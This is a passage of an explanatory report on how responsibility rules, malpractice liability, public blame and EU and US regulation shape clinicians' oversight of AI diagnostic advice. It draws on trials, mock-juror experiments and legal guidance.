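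There were four groups of 24. The control group read no specific statement about responsibility. The second group read that the physician alone was responsible for the final diagnosis and its consequences, and the third read that the physician and the AI shared responsibility equally. In the fourth condition, which Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility, participants who disagreed with the model saw reminders of responsibility that prompted them to check the case again.

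| Responsibility rule | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement (control) | 59.2% | n/a | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.193 |
| Physician and AI equally responsible | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.383 |
| Reminder when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% | +12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.040 |

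Only the group with reminders was significantly more accurate than the control group, by just over one case in ten. Full responsibility made no clear difference, perhaps because the physicians already assumed they were responsible. The group with equal responsibility was less accurate, which could be due to chance, but its confidence was significantly further from its accuracy.

Liu and Wu define the gap in the last column as the absolute difference between confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and correctness, which is 1 or 0. If they had averaged this case by case, the group with reminders could have reached 0.040 only by being almost certain of every right answer and having almost no confidence in the wrong ones. The figures make more sense as the difference between average confidence and average accuracy. In that case, if the physicians with equal responsibility were overconfident, they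 were about 88% confident on average but right half the time.

The experiment does not show that the responsibility rule itself improved diagnosis, because each group also saw a different prompt while deciding whether to revise. A prompt to "check this case again", with no mention of responsibility, might have worked just as well. The traffic-light warning tested by Qazi and colleagues raised physicians' scores without assigning responsibility to anyone. A fifth group with a neutral prompt would have separated the effect of the rule from that of the prompt.

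The physicians' changes of mind are also puzzling. The group with reminders and the group with equal responsibility both revised more answers than the control group, with no significant difference between the two. Yet after seeing advice on the same cases, one of the two was 22 points more accurate than the other. Differences in initial accuracy too small to detect in groups of 24 could explain some of this gap. Explaining the rest would require knowing how often each group changed right answers to wrong ones and wrong answers to right ones, as well as GPT-5.2's own accuracy, which the results do not give.

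The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), lists about ten minutes for the whole session, including the final questionnaire. That is less than a minute per case, compared with more than ten minutes in Everett and colleagues' trial of reading order. A reminder may help a hurried physician more than one who has already thought carefully.

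Liu and Wu recorded their plan on a platform other than the clinical registry before collecting data, and they state that the outcomes and analyses did not change. They submitted the trial to the registry only in April 2026, after it had ended in January. The registry entry dates the first enrolment to 1 December 2025, before the ethics approval on 27 December. This may be a clerical error, but it needs an explanation.

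No physician could lose a licence or a lawsuit over these cases, so the experiment tested statements about responsibility, not liability itself. The experiment is a reason to try such a reminder in a hospital, though the effect might fade there as staff get used to it. The reminder also cannot help when the physician and the model make the same mistake, because they agree.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

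Clinicians who worry about being sued may want to know how a jury would view their disagreement with a model. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented cases, one in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed and one in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about AI. The table shows the results for the brain bleed.

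| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and its false omission rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same error each time, but jurors judged it more harshly when the AI had been right. The false omission rate is the share of a model's negative results that are wrong. In the example of the 100 clot scans, 2 of the 74 scans the model leaves unflagged contain clots, so the rate is 2.7%. Jurors who saw a false omission rate were more lenient when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed.

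A radiologist sued for rejecting a flag would want the jury to know how often flags are wrong. In the clot example, 8 of the 26 flags (31%) are false alarms. But the lawsuit covers only the flag she wrongly rejected, so the jury doesn't see the false alarms she was right to reject.

The same team then tested whether jurors judge a radiologist differently if he reads the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, rather than only after. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of a 2026 article in *Nature Health*, reports the experiment, in which 282 participants acting as jurors considered the same brain bleed case. The AI correctly flags the scan but the radiologist finds no bleeding, and the patient is given a clot-dissolving drug and suffers irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after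 seeing the flag, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) found that he had not met his duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when he had read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards.

The second reading did not help this patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times, but it did make him look more careful. The experiment cannot show whether jurors valued the extra reading or that he had formed his own opinion first, because both changed together. It also does not show whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality, as AJMC (2026) points out.

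Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case, so these percentages do not predict verdicts. Most malpractice cases also settle out of court, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Even so, lawyers negotiating a settlement may consider how a jury would react.

### How the public judges the hospital

Patients can blame the hospital as well as the clinician. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *npj Digital Public Health*) reports two experiments in which participants rated how responsible a hospital was for harm to a patient and how likely they would be to complain or take legal action.

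The first experiment had 299 participants, nearly all from the UK. They held the hospital most responsible when AI worked alone (average rating 5.80), less when a physician and AI worked together (5.10), and least when a physician worked alone (4.67). Complaints and legal action followed the same order.

The second experiment, with 602 participants, compared three kinds of collaboration. Physicians' involvement ranged from checking only the areas the AI had flagged to making a full independent assessment.

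| Who made the assessment | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of a complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| "Autonomous" collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| "Sequential" collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| "Interactive" collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Compared with AI alone, only interactive collaboration significantly reduced blame and the likelihood of complaints. The difference for legal action could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that interactive collaboration also did better than sequential collaboration on responsibility (p about 0.01) and complaints (0.03), with no clear difference on legal action (0.37).

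Researchers, including some at the University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, conclude that physicians' oversight needs to be both visible and meaningful. The public's reaction is reasonable, because a physician who checks only flagged areas can reject false alarms but has little chance of finding what the model missed. A full assessment can catch both kinds of error, but it takes up much of the time the hospital hoped to save.

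These participants were reacting to a description, not to harm they had suffered, and someone who says she would sue may never contact a lawyer. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how people compare the arrangements than of how many lawsuits a hospital would face.

### How fear of liability changes a decision

Fear of a lawsuit can lead a clinician to follow advice they should reject. Suppose the resident reads the flagged clot scan and correctly puts the chance of a clot at 50%. He should withhold the drug, because the hospital's treatment threshold is 60%. But he knows that the flag will count against him if he withholds it and the patient has a clot. If this fear raises the weight he gives a missed clot from 1 to 3, while the weight of an unnecessary anticoagulant stays at 1.5, his personal threshold falls to 1.5 / (1.5 + 3), or 33%. He then recommends treatment, which exposes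 the patient to a risk of bleeding.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers in the mock-juror studies, sees the same incentive in radiology. He told Penn State that when radiologists avoid disagreeing with AI, patients go through anxiety and unnecessary follow-up tests.

Fear of liability can also make a clinician ignore good advice. A model might recommend an unusual chemotherapy dose because it would suit a particular patient better than the standard one. If the patient gets worse on the standard dose, the oncologist can point to the guidelines, but if the patient gets worse on the unusual dose, she has to defend both the dose and her reliance on software. Tacconelli and colleagues trace this argument to Price and colleagues (2019), who warned that malpractice law might discourage doctors from using AI to personalise treatment.

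Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether people would judge the oncologist this way. They surveyed members of the public in the US and Germany, as well as German physicians, who stood in for the experts German courts rely on. Each participant read one version of a case in which a woman with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy, and rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

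| AI's advice and the physician's response | Dose given | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint.)

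All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice than to accept it. None of them rated accepting nonstandard advice significantly differently from rejecting it. The oncologist's fear therefore seems exaggerated, at least for a tool that her hospital uses routinely. The US result also matches that of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a 2021 experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer with 2,000 US adults.

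Giving standard care did not fully protect a doctor who had overruled the AI. The US public rated the standard dose at 5.45 when the AI had recommended it and 5.03 when the physician had given it against the AI's advice, although the patient got the same dose and came to harm in both cases.

Tacconelli and colleagues call the ratings for accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice "statistically equivalent". Their test treats ratings as equivalent if they differ by up to half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points. By that standard, the German public's ratings for accepting and rejecting standard advice would be equivalent too, although the researchers treat that 0.51-point difference as important. The sample of German physicians was also too small to rule out a moderate preference for accepting nonstandard advice. The final analysis excluded 43% of participants because they failed attention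 checks or didn't finish.

A clinician might also try to protect herself by not opening the tool. Suppose a radiologist misses ten brain bleeds without AI, and every miss leads to a lawsuit. At the rate in the first mock-juror study, jurors would side with the patient in about 5.6 of those cases. With AI she misses only six, three of which the AI had flagged. Jurors would side with the patient in 75% of those three and 50% of the others, or about 3.8 cases in total. She faces fewer lawsuits with AI, though each is harder to defend on average. If the tool doesn't reduce her misses, using it raises her legal risk once the AI has flagged more than about a quarter of them. Avoiding the tool may not hide her disagreement with the AI, since *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions store the AI's findings permanently with the images.

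### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and on "deployers", the organisations that use them, such as hospitals. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current wording.

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and retain the logs they control.

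These duties address the problem of liability without power. A hospital that gave a radiologist 12 seconds per X-ray would find it hard to argue that it had supported her oversight. But the Act sets no minimum reading time, and Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. The Act therefore does not by itself rule out deferral, in which the model decides some cases alone, although medical laws might.

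The duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A clot-detection model that needs outside certification as a medical device would normally fall under the later date.

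A supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Two hospitals could therefore use similar models under different rules in 2029.

Hospitals already have a weaker duty concerning staff knowledge. The Act originally required them to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, but since the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they only have to take measures to support its development.

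### What US rules leave to the hospital

The main federal rule on decision support software in the US concerns whether a product counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four criteria, which the FDA interprets in guidance revised in January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) gives the first criterion, and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the others:

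- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from certain medical equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on it.

Software that looks for clots on a scan fails the first criterion, even if a radiologist can easily check its output. A language model that comments on written notes could meet all four criteria. A developer who wants the exemption therefore has a reason to show clinicians the basis for each recommendation.

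The 2026 guidance is less strict about software that gives a single recommendation. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* lists "enforcement discretion" for such software among the main changes, so the FDA may choose not to enforce its device rules. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, physicians made better decisions with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid, so a rule that pushed developers towards lists would not necessarily have made their software safer.

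According to the National Law Review, the FDA also considers how urgent the decision is and how much of it the software automates when judging whether a clinician can review the advice independently. A tool that recommends an anticoagulant in an emergency is therefore more likely to count as a medical device than one that suggests a change to next month's tablets.

The exemption depends on what the developer intends and what the software makes possible. It does not require hospitals to give clinicians time to review the software's recommendations. If a clinician accepts a recommendation without checking it, the patient may get advice that neither the FDA nor a clinician has examined. The guidance also doesn't specify who may override a model or who pays compensation, which still depend on hospital policy and malpractice law.

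### When a clinician must decide

Some laws directly specify who may make a decision. For example, an Illinois law of August 2025 prohibits AI therapy. Such a ban prevents a model from taking over therapists' work, but it also prevents people who cannot find a therapist from getting care from a model.

In its WISeR pilot, Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing the use of AI to speed up prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. Senate Democrats have introduced a resolution to roll back the pilot, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*. A refusal can delay a treatment or prevent the patient from getting it, even though such a model does not choose the treatment.

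In June 2026, the House of Delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, opposed the use of autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of a physician's review in coverage decisions. For clinical decision support, it called for standards on evidence, validation and transparency, and the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment". In a 2025 AMA survey, 61% of physicians were alarmed by insurers' growing reliance on AI for prior authorisation.

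The AMA's policy is a professional position with no legal force, and doctors have an interest in keeping their authority. Physician review can protect patients from a model's errors, but only if physicians have the means to find those errors. A rule that requires only a physician's approval would allow the radiologist to spend 12 seconds on each X-ray. The AMA is more specific about audits of AI-driven clinical review tools, calling for a comprehensive review every year and further audits after significant changes to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines.
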